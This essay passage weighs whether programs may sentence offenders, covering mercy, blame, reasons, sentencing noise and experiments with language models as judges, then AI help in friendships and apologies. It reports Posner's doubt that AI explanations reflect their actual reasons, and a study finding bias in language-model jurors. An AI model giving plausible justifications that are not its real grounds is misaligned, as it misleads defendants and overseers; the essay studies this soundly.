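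A judge with a large inheritance could legally be tried for burglary, but she almost certainly never will be. If role-reversibility only requires that the law apply to her, she satisfies it, though only formally, as in Anatole France's remark that the law forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. If it requires a real chance that she will be tried, she fails, and so do many actual judges. Pasquale's review supports both readings. He says that a judge must be *eligible* to be subject to the laws she applies, which she is. But he also says that the state owes people someone who can understand "on a visceral level" what it is like to lose one's benefits, which she may not.

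Brennan-Marquez and Henderson might prefer a reading between these two. They say that the person judged could have been any of us, and with other parents and worse luck the wealthy judge might have been the burglar. This reading also covers a youth court judge, who can never again be sentenced as a fourteen-year-old but was once fourteen. A program fails the test because it could not have been born into a burglar's life. But the test now concerns a shared human condition more than whether the law applies to the judge, and this comes close to the vulnerability that Susienka thought a judge must share to recognise a defendant.

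Some small jurisdictions recruit judges from abroad. Such a judge could go to prison for a burglary she committed there, but when she retires to her own country, most of the laws she interpreted will no longer affect her. She also can't describe those laws as limits that "we" placed on ourselves. This is a serious defect under the account of judging in *Public Constitutional AI* (2024). On that account, judges have authority because people see them as embodying the values of the community they serve, and they must take part in the community that their judgments help to form.

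Tasioulas's account can accommodate the foreign judge more easily, because he thinks reciprocity exists at two levels. At the cosmopolitan level, human beings recognise each other as rational agents trying to act on good reasons. At the political level, members of one community do this in relation to their own law. The foreign judge offers cosmopolitan reciprocity but little of the political kind. Defendants might prefer a judge from their own country, but few people would say that a foreign judge's sentences wrong everyone who receives them. If those few are mistaken, shared citizenship is desirable but not essential. This is a difficulty for Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, who base their whole case on self-government.

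Suppose a country gives its judges lifelong immunity from prosecution. One of them is wise and conscientious and would never break the law. She understands what three years in prison will do to the burglar she is sentencing, and she takes responsibility for the sentence, so Susienka should have no objection to her. But Brennan-Marquez and Henderson have to say that she violates equality between judge and judged just as a machine does.

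They are right that something is wrong with an immune judge. Even if we were certain that she would never commit a crime, we could object to one citizen's standing above the law that binds the rest. It is hard to make the same complaint about a program, because being immune from prosecution makes it no more privileged than a speed camera. In Sparks and Jayaram's view, automation even removes a human hierarchy, since no citizen then sits above the burglar as judge. The example of the immune judge is therefore a good argument against putting people above the law, but it doesn't show that only someone under the law may judge, and Afrouzi has the stronger argument in this case.

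If an elected legislature adopts a sentencing program and exempts nobody, a member who commits burglary gets the same sentence as anyone else, much as members already get the fixed fine when a camera catches them speeding. The citizens have then placed limits on themselves through their representatives, which is what Brennan-Marquez and Henderson wanted the judge to be able to say. They also wanted the defendant to be able to say that citizens do the judging, but here no citizen judges his case.

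How much this matters depends on how much the law leaves to be judged. If the legislature has drawn up a grid that sets the sentence by the offence and the offender's record, legislators have already weighed the values and the program only looks up the answer. But a program trained on thousands of past sentences may give a burglar's remorse a weight that no legislator foresaw or approved. In that case, nobody who is subject to the law has made that judgement. On this argument, a crude grid is more respectable than a sophisticated model, even though the model would probably fit the sentence to the offender better.

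*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) follows the political philosopher Philip Pettit in holding that a democratic state needs a system of control in which individuals share equally, and argues that a system that delegates decisions to AI could not guarantee this. The paper objects to replacing voting, which is a much bigger step than automating sentencing. A legislature that understands its sentencing program and can repeal it next year keeps a good deal of control. The problem of the wealthy judge remains, however, because few legislators will ever be sentenced for burglary and they may be careless about a penalty that falls mainly on other people.

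### Whether mercy needs a human

In a later paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) claim that role-reversibility, meaning the judge's own exposure to judgement, "facilitates mercy", that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

Mercy spares someone punishment that he deserves. If our burglar deserves three years and the judge gives him two and a half because his mother is dying, the judge shows him mercy. Mercy differs from *equity*, in which a judge departs from a legal rule because following it would produce an injustice that its makers didn't foresee.

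Someone who might need mercy herself may well be readier to show it, but people can be merciful without being subject to the law. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez trace their idea back through Greek philosophy to the Roman writer Seneca, who addressed his treatise on mercy to the emperor Nero. No court was in a position to try Nero, but he could still be merciful. He did have reason to fear assassins. Merlin CCC's *Seneca on Clemency, or Mercy* (2023) points out that the treatise's opening says more about how mercy would make him better loved, better obeyed and less likely to face plots than about why mercy is good in itself.

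Exposure may also make judges more merciful to some defendants than to others, because it is easier to think "that could have been me" about someone who resembles us. A judge who drives home tired after dinner parties may feel this about a careless driver but not about a burglar.

Brennan-Marquez may since have softened his bolder claim, that nobody can automate mercy. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which describes a lecture he gave that February, says only that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than justice, because mercy is by definition undeserved and legal rules can't fully explain it.

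Suppose a rule takes six months off the sentence of any burglar whose mother is dying. Such a burglar is entitled to the reduction, so a judge who grants it is giving him his due, not showing mercy. By this argument, if a program can only apply such rules, it can never show mercy.

Tasioulas would reject the first part of this, because he thinks legal rules can themselves express mercy. His example is a sentencing guideline that treats an offender's repentance as a reason for leniency. A government that releases all its elderly prisoners on a national holiday also seems to show them mercy, and a computer program could draw up the list of prisoners to release.

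Leniency that no rule explains isn't always mercy. A program could pick one burglar in every hundred at random and take six months off his sentence. He wouldn't deserve it, and nothing about him would explain it, but it would be luck rather than mercy. Nobody would have felt for him and chosen to spare him. If that is what makes leniency merciful, the argument about mercy depends on a machine's inability to feel compassion, which was already part of the case that a machine can't give recognition. The judge's own exposure to the law adds little to it.

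### Whether mercy is fair

Kant thought that showing mercy to offenders was, outside a narrow class of cases, the greatest injustice. Gray (2024), in *Mercy in Context*, lists more recent critics. Jeffrie Murphy calls mercy a vice that comes from "morally dangerous sentimentality", and Dan Markel says that it undermines a norm of reciprocity and fair dealing for both victim and offender. Tasioulas defends human judges by appealing to reciprocity, so Markel's objection makes it harder to defend them by appealing to mercy as well. Gray also names defenders of mercy, including Martha Nussbaum, Antony Duff and Carol Steiker.

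The critics worry about cases like this one. Two burglars both deserve three years and both have a dying mother, but the judge takes six months off only one sentence. If some difference between them justifies this, the judge should be able to name it and give the same reduction to everyone else in that position. If there isn't one, the other burglar has a fair complaint.

Tasioulas defends mercy well by arguing that a judge who departs from a rule needn't add noise, because there can be objective reasons for mercy and judges may follow them reliably. A defendant's dying mother could be such a reason, even though her illness has no bearing on what he deserves. But the more reliably mercy follows reasons that a judge can name, the easier it is for a program to follow them too. The best defence of mercy against the charge of unfairness is that it largely stays within rules, whereas Henderson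 and Brennan-Marquez's argument depends on mercy falling outside them.

An invented example illustrates the downside of unpredictable mercy. Two judges each sentence 100 burglars a year who have a dying parent. One judge takes six months off the sentences of 80 of them, and the other does so for only 20, for a combined reduction of 600 months. A computer program could achieve the same total by taking three months off all 200 sentences. The 100 burglars to whom the judges showed leniency would each serve three months more, and the other 100 would each serve three months less.

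One advantage of the judges' method is that a person looked at another person and decided to spare him. This may mean a great deal to a burglar, perhaps because nobody owed it to him. But the 100 who got nothing lose out, and many of them would have got six months off before the other judge. Huq's remark that nobody has a right to mercy doesn't answer their complaint, because they can object to unequal treatment without claiming such a right.

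A state could also keep human mercy without human sentencing by letting a program pass every sentence and giving a panel of citizens the power to reduce sentences but never to increase them. The panel's members would be as exposed to the law as any juror. Gray reports that Ross Harrison and others think criminal institutions can't show mercy without contradicting their own logic. The panel might suit some of these critics because it could sit outside the courts. A Cato Institute commentary on a discussion of mercy between two federal judges, Stephanos Bibas and Richard Sullivan, similarly recommends better-informed and more powerful juries. The argument from mercy therefore supports letting a human shorten the burglar's sentence much more strongly than it supports requiring a human to impose it.

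## Blame, reasons and consistency in criminal sentencing

A court that gives a burglar three years is deciding what the state will do to him, and many philosophers think it is also blaming him for what he did. This decision can't be true or false, whereas a prediction that he will offend again can be true whoever makes it. If sentencing requires blame and only a person can blame someone, a program couldn't sentence anybody, even if all its predictions were right.

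### Punishment as condemnation

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the classic account of punishment as blame in *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965). He argued that punishment differs from mere penalties, such as parking tickets, because it is a conventional way of expressing resentment and disapproval. The difference can't just be how unpleasant they are. A state may quarantine a traveller for as long as it locks up a petty thief, but it doesn't condemn her by doing so. Because punishment expresses disapproval, a government can disown a pilot's unauthorised attack on another country's aircraft by punishing him.

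Antony Duff, a British philosopher of criminal law, thinks the state should *communicate* with the offender rather than only express disapproval, which it could do even if he weren't listening. At trial, the state calls him to answer a charge, and through punishment it should try to bring him to see why what he did was wrong. He may refuse to accept that it was wrong, but the court must treat him as someone who could accept it.

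On both accounts, prediction is a minor part of sentencing. A burglar who will certainly never offend again still deserves blame for the burglary. Someone who thinks punishment exists only to reduce crime would disagree, and would see condemnation as one more way to do so. She could let a program pass sentence if its condemnation reduced crime as much as a judge's did, so the argument from blame depends on a theory of punishment that she rejects.

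### Standing to blame

The argument against a sentencing program runs as follows:

1. To sentence an offender is partly to condemn him.
2. Only someone with standing to blame him can condemn him.
3. A program has no standing to blame anyone.
4. So a program can't sentence an offender, even if it picks the right number of months.

*Standing* is the entitlement to blame someone, which is separate from whether that person deserves it. If you break a promise to your sister, she can reproach you, but a stranger on the bus has little standing to do so. The philosopher G. A. Cohen pointed out that people can also lose standing by doing the same thing themselves or by helping the wrongdoer, even if their criticism is accurate. Duff holds that criminals answer to their fellow citizens for wrongs that concern the public, and a program isn't a fellow citizen.

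But a hypocrite does blame people, though he has no right to, whereas a sentencing program seems unable to blame anyone. The second premise therefore has to cover the capacity to blame as well as the right to. This helps the argument in one way, because a parliament could give a program legal authority but couldn't make it capable of blame.

The usual reply is that the state condemns the offender, whoever or whatever sets the sentence. Feinberg's definition allows this, since the disapproval may belong to the people "in whose name" the authority punishes. A judge who privately pities the burglar still condemns him when she passes sentence. In England, a judge must impose a life sentence for murder and can set only the minimum term, but nobody denies that the life sentence expresses condemnation. If Parliament can condemn murderers it has never met, perhaps it can also condemn burglars by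 having a program set their sentences.

The reply seems right about who condemns the burglar, but it is less convincing about how severely. If punishment expresses blame, a longer sentence expresses more of it, so whatever determines the length of the sentence also determines the degree of blame. Legislators chose the penalty for murder themselves, but a program trained on past sentences may produce a sentence of 20 months without any official having judged the burglary to be that serious. Even if the state accepts responsibility for the sentence in advance, it is hard to see how its length expresses the state's view of the burglary.

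Duff's account raises a further difficulty, because communication requires someone the burglar can answer to. A court could have a judge hear him, convict him and tell him what he is being blamed for, while a program set the term. That would meet most of the requirement. But if the judge couldn't change the term, he couldn't influence his sentence by persuading her, and he might reasonably feel that he was talking to the wrong party.

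Keeping a human judge can't give the state standing to condemn someone if it lacks that standing. Duff worries that a state that has done someone a serious injustice may have lost the right to call him to account. The judge condemns him in that state's name, so the worry applies to her as much as to a sentencing program.

### Reasons that somebody held

The burglar may also want to know why he got 20 months. A program can print an explanation, but perhaps he is owed the reasons that actually led someone to the decision. Afrouzi argues for something close to this in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*.

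Afrouzi borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's Martian, who is so good at physics that he can predict everything people do from the movements of particles, and makes him a judge. The Martian calculates what ink marks a human judge's printer would have produced and issues them as his ruling. A second judge, the *syntax monster*, gets the same result from patterns in existing texts. Both rulings match the human judge's word for word, including her reasons.

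Suppose the ruling is that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The Martian's honest answer is that the particles were arranged in such a way that a human judge would have ordered it. Tom could reasonably laugh and go home, because he wanted to know what justified the order and the Martian has told him only what caused it. The same method would be fine for an economist's market forecast, which rests on causes and correlations anyway. The argument has four steps:

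1. The basis of a legal decision should include a *normative* reason, which is one that at least attempts to justify what the decision demands.
2. An AI judge reaches its decisions from correlations, and perhaps causes, however accurate it becomes.
3. A correlation or a cause doesn't even attempt to justify a demand.
4. So an AI judge's decision lacks something that legal decisions should have, even when a good human judge would have written exactly the same words.

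The first step requires very little of human judges. A judge who mechanically applies a foolish rule meets this requirement, because "there is a rule" is at least the right kind of answer to Tom. In a footnote, Afrouzi accepts that even a tyrant's whim would be enough.

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, thinks that once AI judges can write persuasive legal arguments, there will be little reason to prefer human ones. Afrouzi answers that reasons added afterwards don't show what the decision was based on, since anyone could write a good justification for the Martian's ruling. He also points out that many cases have no right outcome before a court decides them, so an outcome is right partly because an acceptable process produced it. This is a good point about sentencing, because it is hard to believe that a burglary deserves exactly 14 months and not 15. The sentence's authority therefore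 depends heavily on how the court reached it.

A human could review each decision from the beginning and supply a real reason, but then the program would save no work. The objection doesn't apply to traffic lights because they don't decide anything. The law requires drivers to stop at red, and the light only determines when that rule applies.

The second step is the most doubtful. Afrouzi stipulates that the monster can only extrapolate from texts, but he has to show that this is true of AI. He says that when an AI system appears to decide something, it is really predicting what people would regard as correct. But recent language models often work through a problem in writing before they answer, and what they write can affect the answer. If a model writes that the house was occupied, cites a guideline that lists this as an aggravating factor, and adds six months to the sentence, the guideline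 seems to have played some part in the decision, even though the model learned to do this from patterns in data.

Afrouzi considers the similar objection that human reasoning comes from neurons, even though no neuron understands justification. He replies that neurons correspond to a computer's circuits, and that conscious reasoning can't be reduced to neurons in the way an algorithm can be reduced to circuits. But he must also explain why something that can be reduced to circuits can't be reasoning, and the thought experiment only assumes that it can't.

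A model's written reasoning may still be misleading. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Eric Posner, a law professor there, said in an April 2026 lecture that AI systems produce plausible arguments, but that it isn't clear whether these arguments motivate their decisions. So we can't assume that a sentencing program's explanation is its actual reason for a sentence, though this doesn't prove that it has no reasons.

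Even if Afrouzi is right about AI, the loss may be small. A sentence based on a judge's whim would pass his test, while a program's carefully argued and proportionate sentence, which most burglars would presumably prefer, would fail it. He can say that the test is only a minimum, but it doesn't seem worth keeping people in prison for many extra days to meet a minimum that a tyrant can meet.

### How transparent judges are

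Vincent Chiao, a philosopher of criminal law, argues that human judges are hardly more transparent than algorithms. He thinks we should compare a proposed program with the courts we have. A judge writes her reasons knowing that an appeal court may read them. She could give a burglar 20 months because his manner irritated her, then find respectable grounds and sincerely believe they were her reasons. With a program, we can change the burglar's postcode and run the case again to see whether the sentence changes, a test that would be hard to run on a judge who remembered him.

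Afrouzi says this kind of objection proves too much, because if human judges also lack reasons, the whole legal system is in trouble and AI judges are no better off. That is a fair reply to someone who claims machines meet the ideal, but it doesn't answer Chiao. If neither human judges nor programs met the ideal, the ideal would give us no reason to choose either, and we might as well use the more consistent one. Afrouzi's better reply is that we know what an AI judge's decisions rest on, while we only suspect human judges of hiding their real reasons, perhaps from themselves.

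He finds juries harder to explain because jurors deliberate in secret, give no reasons and may vote the same way on different grounds. He suggests, among other answers, that each juror has a reason for her vote even if nobody hears it, but he isn't sure this works and may have to exclude jury trials from his argument. If a defendant can be found guilty without hearing any reasons, he can't simply be owed an explanation. He may instead be owed a verdict from someone who was convinced of his guilt, which is closer to what Susienka wants from a judge.

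In sentencing, even an honest judge's reasons usually don't determine an exact number. An occupied house, two previous convictions and a guilty plea may explain why a burglar is going to prison and why he isn't going for five years, but they rarely explain why he got 20 months rather than 18. If a judge gave reasons for a range and a program picked the number within it, the burglar would lose few reasons that a judge would actually have had.

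### Noise

In a 1981 study, 208 American federal judges read the same 16 hypothetical cases and proposed sentences. They unanimously agreed on prison in only three. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein calculate that the average sentence was 7 years, and that two judges picked at random would differ by nearly 4 years on the same case. Some of this variation came from judges who were harsher in general, and the rest from judges who were unusually harsh or lenient about particular cases. The differences are large enough to be worrying, although the figures may not fit a modern court because the judges worked from short descriptions and federal sentencing guidelines did not yet exist.

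In 1977, the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato suggested that computers would treat the same facts alike whatever a litigant's race or wealth, unless someone programmed them to be biased. The English barrister David Pannick has wondered whether a program might make sentences more consistent and save money on appeals. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) quotes both.

Treating like cases alike matters even more if punishment expresses blame. When two burglars commit the same offence and the first gets 12 months while the second gets 20, the state has condemned the second much more severely for the same wrong. The second burglar therefore has a strong complaint against human judges under the expressive theory, even though that theory seemed to favour them.

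Consistent decisions can be unfair. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* reports that language models decided cases more consistently than human jurors but showed biases, particularly against White defendants and in cases with several accusations. The models decided guilt, not sentence length. A sentencing program with a similar bias could apply it in every court in the country, whereas individual judges' biases sometimes cancel out.

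The Danish philosopher Jesper Ryberg gives a more careful defence of AI in sentencing than an appeal to uniformity alone. In *Sentencing Disparity and Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that someone who wants offenders to get what they deserve needn't welcome more uniform sentences. A program that learns from past sentences will also go wrong if those sentences were wrong. The case for the program therefore has to be that it brings sentences closer to the right ones. If it does, opacity is a weaker objection, because an offender who deserves 12 months gains little from a clear explanation of why he got 20.

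### Twelve months or twenty

Suppose a court sentences 200 burglars a year, who all have the same record and committed the same offence. It assigns them at random to two judges, 100 each. One judge always gives 12 months and the other always gives 20. A program trained on their past sentences would give everyone the average, 16 months.

The total time in prison is 3,200 months either way. With the program, 100 burglars would serve four months more and the other 100 would serve four months less. Whether that is an improvement depends on what they deserve:

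| Sentence that each burglar deserves | Undeserved months in total, with the judges | Undeserved months in total, with the program |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 800 | 800 |
| 14 months | 600 | 400 |
| 16 months | 400 | 0 |
| 20 months | 0 | 0 |

If 12 months is the right sentence, the program makes all 200 burglars serve four months too many, while the judges make 100 of them serve eight months too many. The state could set the program to give 12 months instead, but only if it knew that 12 was right, and then it could also tell the harsher judge to give 12.

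There may be no single right sentence for a crime. The criminologist Norval Morris thought that desert only sets outer limits, and that no sentence within them is undeserved. If two judges give burglars 12 and 20 months for the same offence, and both sentences fall within the limits, neither judge is punishing too much. But the burglar who got 20 months can still ask why he got a longer sentence than the other burglar, when the only reason is that they had different judges.

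How valuable human sentencing must be to justify this gap depends on when we ask a burglar. Before the court assigns him a judge, he has an even chance of getting 12 or 20 months, an average of 16, which is what the program would give him. If every month in prison is equally bad, the gap makes him no worse off on average, so even a slight preference for a human judge would justify it.

Longer sentences may do disproportionate harm, though, because a man who has already lost his job may go on to lose his home and his marriage. If the harm of a sentence grows with the square of its length, an equal chance of 12 or 20 months is as bad as a certain sentence of √((12² + 20²) ÷ 2), or about 16.5 months. That is about half a month longer than the 16-month average, so having a human judge would have to be worth about half a month in prison to the defendant.

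Once he knows that he has the harsher judge, he can expect a sentence four months longer than the program would have given him. A government choosing a system for everybody can reasonably start from the smaller figure, because it doesn't know who will get which judge. But it still has to justify the system to the 100 burglars who get the extra four months, and telling them they might have had the more lenient judge does little to justify it.

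Most of these extra months, however, come from having one judge work alone rather than from having a human decide. If both judges heard every case and averaged their sentences, all 200 burglars would get 16 months from a human court. This would double the judges' work. Sentencing guidelines would be cheaper, and if they brought the two judges to 15 and 17 months, a burglar with the harsher judge would get one extra month instead of four. Afrouzi says that courts are slow and inconsistent because governments choose to underfund them, and that we don't have to pick between the present courts and AI judges. That is true, but defendants may still face that choice if their government won't pay for better courts.

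### How fair a robot court seems

Chen and colleagues tested whether Americans think that robot judges are less fair than human ones. In two experiments, a large sample of people read short stories in which a judge decided on a refund for a damaged product, bail before trial or a prison sentence. The researchers varied whether the judge was a human or an algorithm, whether the person affected had a hearing, and whether the decision was *interpretable*, meaning people could understand how the judge had reached it.

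Participants rated the human proceedings as fairer, but a hearing raised the ratings of both kinds of judge, so people didn't see speaking to a machine as pointless. Hearings and interpretable decisions narrowed the gap. In some comparisons, participants rated an AI judge that offered more of these as just as fair as a human judge who offered less, which the researchers call *algorithmic offsetting*. This shows that people would accept some trade between a human judge and a better procedure, which fits the weight model, but not that they are indifferent when both offer the same procedure.

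Participants' beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness seemed to explain more of the gap than their beliefs about whether the person had a voice or the judge understood him. So the intuition against robot judges, like patients' wariness of medical AI, may be mostly about results. But this analysis was exploratory and can't establish what caused the ratings.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the gap may shrink where people can see figures showing that algorithms are more accurate. This could happen with bail, but not with sentences, because later events can't prove a sentence right or wrong. The ratings also concern fairness, and someone could consider a robot court perfectly fair without thinking it had condemned anybody. Actual defendants, who have months of their lives at stake, might answer differently.

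### Language models on appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal by a man convicted of war crimes, which 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experiment independently varied whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. The judges responded to sympathy but not much to precedent. GPT-4o did the opposite, as had law students in the earlier experiment.

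Posner and Saran tried to make the model behave more like the judges. Among other things, they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and told it to consider sympathy. It would mention the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the two researchers generated with another language model and lightly edited, concludes that this tendency is built into the model's architecture, but the failure of some prompts on one model can't show that.

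The summary also suggests that experienced judges depart from the rules because good judging requires it. Posner makes a similar point when he asks whether anyone would want law students as judges. But experience can teach bad habits as well as wisdom, and the experiment doesn't show which the judges had learned. Making a good impression doesn't give a war criminal a better claim to be acquitted.

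This case is also a risky basis for conclusions about sentencing. The sympathetic facts had no legal bearing on the appeal, so a model that followed the law had to ignore them. In sentencing, judges must often consider the offender's remorse, age or family by law, so a strict formalist would have to take them into account. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that GPT-4o would overlook the burglar's dying mother if the sentencing rules made her illness relevant. There is some reason to doubt that the model would respond to it otherwise.

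Someone who values that response could appeal to *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress* (van Grunsven, 2026). Following the philosopher Iris Murdoch, van Grunsven thinks that seeing another person properly takes continual effort, and that anyone with a fixed picture of that person has already misperceived them. A judge has to respond to the particular defendant, whose life no category fully captures. On this view, the judges' sympathy might be a form of perception that the model lacks.

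But van Grunsven also says that people less readily see some lives, including those of Black, disabled and autistic people. If judges' sympathy follows the same pattern, judges may be least likely to properly see the defendants who most need it.

Posner later tried newer models on a *choice-of-law* problem, in which a court must decide which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School, human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes, while the models applied the rules consistently and made none. The result is impressive, but this is close to the easiest possible test for a sentencing program, because the problem had a legally correct answer and nobody had to decide how much blame anyone deserved.

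Models have done much worse on other legal work. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes about public contracts. They scored 72 per cent on facts but less than 40 per cent on legal reasoning. Human examiners warned that one judgment looked legitimate until it was read carefully. Another language model also graded the answers, and its marks differed substantially from the examiners'. The models tested are now about a year old and later ones may pass, so the result is a stronger reason not to let one model check another than to rule out AI judges permanently.

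Posner expects judges to stay and to rely quietly on AI. For a case so close that it could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Judges often face such a choice over the last few months of a burglar's sentence, when no reason settles whether to add them. People can challenge a judge about that choice in a way that they can't challenge a program. But the burglar who got 20 months might reply that if the reasons don't settle it, he should have got the same sentence as the man in the next cell.

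## Choosing for another's sake in personal relationships

We want the people close to us to do some things because of who we are. Someone who treated us exactly as she treated everyone else would hardly be a friend, whereas a good judge gives a burglar the sentence she would give anyone else who had done the same thing. A program that chose on a friend's behalf might choose well, yet not because of who we are.

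### The visitor who came out of duty

*La schizophrénie des théories éthiques contemporaines* (Stocker, 2008), a French translation of Stocker's 1976 paper, contains the classic example of the hospital visitor. Stocker imagines that you are in hospital recovering from a long illness, bored and restless, when Smith visits you again. You tell him he is a good friend for crossing the whole town just to cheer you up. He says he is only doing his duty. You take this for modesty at first, but the longer you talk, the clearer it becomes that he means it literally. He came because he thought he ought to, perhaps as a Christian or a communist, or because he knows nobody who needs cheering up more and is easier to cheer up.

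Smith has kept you company and done nothing wrong, but it is hard to deny that something is missing. Stocker thinks this is because you aren't really the reason for the visit. Smith could just as well have visited another patient who was equally ill and equally easy to cheer up. Stocker thinks it is intolerable to believe that someone we love sees us as replaceable in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Friendship* similarly defines friendship as based on each friend's concern for the other's welfare, for the other's sake.

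Stocker used the example against the moral theories of his day. A utilitarian thinks we should produce as much happiness as possible, and can count friendship among the best sources of it. But if this aim were her motive for every visit and phone call, she would have no friends, because she would care about each person only as a source of happiness. To have friends, she must act on motives that her theory doesn't mention. He called this split between reasons and motives *moral schizophrenia*. He didn't think the split mattered everywhere, since people can change a flat tyre or feed the sick well from any motive.

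Duty also has a place in friendship. A tired friend who would rather stay at home, but comes because she feels she owes it to you, is still a friend. Stocker accepts that there are duties of love and friendship. He adds in a footnote that relatives usually appeal to duty when affection has worn thin, and that how often they act from duty instead of love is a rough measure of how much love is lacking. This may be true over many years, but it is harsh on someone having a bad week. The trouble with Smith is probably that his duty had so little to do with you, not that he thought about duty.

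### One thought too many

The English philosopher Bernard Williams made a related point about a man who can save only one of two drowning people, one of whom is his wife. The example came from Charles Fried, whose principles didn't allow anyone to prefer a person just because of who that person was. Fried admitted that making the husband toss a coin would be absurd, and thought this was a problem he had to answer. Williams replied that the husband needs no justification for saving his wife. If he thinks "it's my wife, and in situations like this it is permissible to save one's wife", he has had "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that he would save her simply because she was his wife.

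Smyth (2018), in *Integration and Authority*, thinks Williams overstated this in two ways. A moral theory needn't require a husband to think about permission while his wife is drowning, since it can recommend that people develop the right habits in advance. It also isn't absurd to ask afterwards why the husband was right. The remaining problem is how the justification fits into his life. Some followers of Kant say that he has good reason to maintain a loving marriage because it helps him do his duty in general. If he believes this and also loves his wife in the ordinary way, the two attitudes will clash, even if he never thinks about either in the water.

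Smyth's first correction counts in favor of the friend who asked an AI system whether to visit you. Many good friends stop to think before visiting, since they may be busy or unsure whether you want company. She was thinking about you if she asked whether you were well enough for visitors, but she was closer to the husband with his extra thought if she asked whether she was obliged to go.

She might also have asked the program how to do the most good on Thursday afternoon, and found you at the top of a list of everyone she knows. Her reason for coming would then be one that Smith may have had, except that a program did the calculation. So consulting a machine makes the wrong motive very easy to act on, though it doesn't by itself give someone that motive.

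### Jamie's apology

The argument against letting a machine choose how to treat a friend, partner or relative runs roughly as follows:

1. Some acts are valuable to the person who receives them partly because a particular person chose them for her sake.
2. If a machine makes the choice, that particular person hasn't made it.
3. So the act loses part of its value, even if everything else about it is the same.

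The first premise requires both that a person act for your sake and that he make the choice himself. Smith meets only the second condition, because he made up his own mind to come but didn't come for your sake. People who rely on AI usually meet only the first. A friend who follows a program's advice may be devoted to you, and then we can't use Smith's visit or the drowning wife to explain what is wrong. We need an example in which the motive is good.

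In *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, Battisti (2025) describes a couple, Jamie and Kia, who are arguing by text message. Jamie pastes Kia's messages into ChatGPT, reads the replies it generates and sends them. The replies express exactly what Jamie means, better than Jamie could have alone. Kia is persuaded and the argument ends.

Many people will feel that Jamie has wronged Kia, and Battisti considers three explanations before giving his own:

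- **Jamie was dishonest.** But Kia could still be unhappy if Jamie had admitted using ChatGPT from the start.
- **Jamie was lazy.** But some people are good at making up after an argument and find it easy, and we don't blame them for that.
- **Jamie wasn't committed to the relationship.** But someone who argues badly may look for help precisely because the relationship matters so much.

His own explanation is that partners have two kinds of obligation to each other. An *outcome-based* obligation requires only that something gets done properly. A man who has agreed to mow the lawn and does it badly can pay a gardener. An *authenticity-based* obligation requires him to do it himself. If he pays a psychologist to console his partner after her sister dies, he has failed her, even if the psychologist is much better at it. Resolving an argument and asking for forgiveness also require such *authentic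 conduct*, whose value depends on that particular person doing it.

Battisti holds that conduct is authentic only if it meets two conditions. The person must go through the thinking and feeling that produce the act, and the act must fit what the partner has come to know of their character. He calls this *second-person* authenticity because the partner assesses it, without anyone having to discover a "true self". Jamie would fail the first condition even after uploading years of messages so that ChatGPT could write exactly as Jamie does.

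The second condition is doubtful. If a man apologises for the first time in ten years of marriage, he is acting out of character, and his wife may value the apology all the more. Battisti tries to allow for this with the example of Anthony, a shy man who takes acting classes and becomes more outgoing. Anthony's partner can still recognise him, either because he changes gradually or because of his reasons for taking the classes. But then the second condition requires little more than that the change come from Anthony, which is close to the first condition.

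### Why the thinking matters

The first condition is more plausible, but we still need to know why it should matter to Kia that Jamie did the thinking. One answer is that she is trying to find out whether the relationship is intact, and she can learn little about that from a program's messages. In an example from Stocker, a patient in a psychiatric hospital asks when he can leave, and the psychiatrist says "very soon". The patient then discovers that the psychiatrist tells people whatever he thinks is good for them to hear. He might learn to work out what the psychiatrist really believes, but they are no longer having much of a conversation. Kia is in a similar position if Jamie sends whatever is most likely to calm her down.

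But that answer is about reliable information on Jamie's feelings, which Kia might get elsewhere. Jamie's brother, for example, may have told her that Jamie cried all night. Weirich (2023), in *ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing*, gives a reason that applies even then. Writing a thank-you note is itself an act of appreciation, and putting love into words is an act of love. Similarly, working out what to say is part of apologising, because Jamie has to go back over what happened and see how it looked to Kia. If ChatGPT works out what to say instead, that part of the apology never takes place, whatever Kia knows about Jamie's feelings.

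Kia therefore receives something different when a program does the thinking. The hospital visit raised the same difficulty for the equal-outcome comparison. Someone who believes that only results count can accept this without giving up that view. Susskind said that patients want health, not neurosurgeons, but that point does not apply to Kia, because she wants Jamie to be involved.

### Obligations that only one person can meet

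Philosophers call an obligation *agent-relative* if what it requires refers to the person who has it. "Her partner should comfort her" is agent-relative, so a neighbour who comforts her doesn't fulfil the partner's obligation. "Somebody should comfort her" is *agent-neutral*, because it doesn't matter who comforts her.

The fact that an obligation is agent-relative isn't enough to rule out having a machine carry it out, though. A father has a special obligation to see that his own children are fed, but a nursery can give them lunch. Battisti considers the objection that mowing the lawn is also the father's job and nobody else's. He answers that the father is responsible for both the lawn and the consoling, but has to do only the consoling in person. Battisti leaves open whether doctors also owe it to patients to do some things in person, such as comforting them.

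Which group a task falls into depends on what the two people reasonably expect of each other. For some couples food shopping is a chore, and for others it is something they do together. So it seems Kia could release Jamie from the obligation. If they both find they argue less cruelly with a program's help, and neither minds, it seems no one has been wronged. It was hard to explain why the burglar couldn't waive his protection under a ban on machine sentencing. That problem doesn't arise here, because an obligation to a partner exists for the partner's sake and she can waive it.

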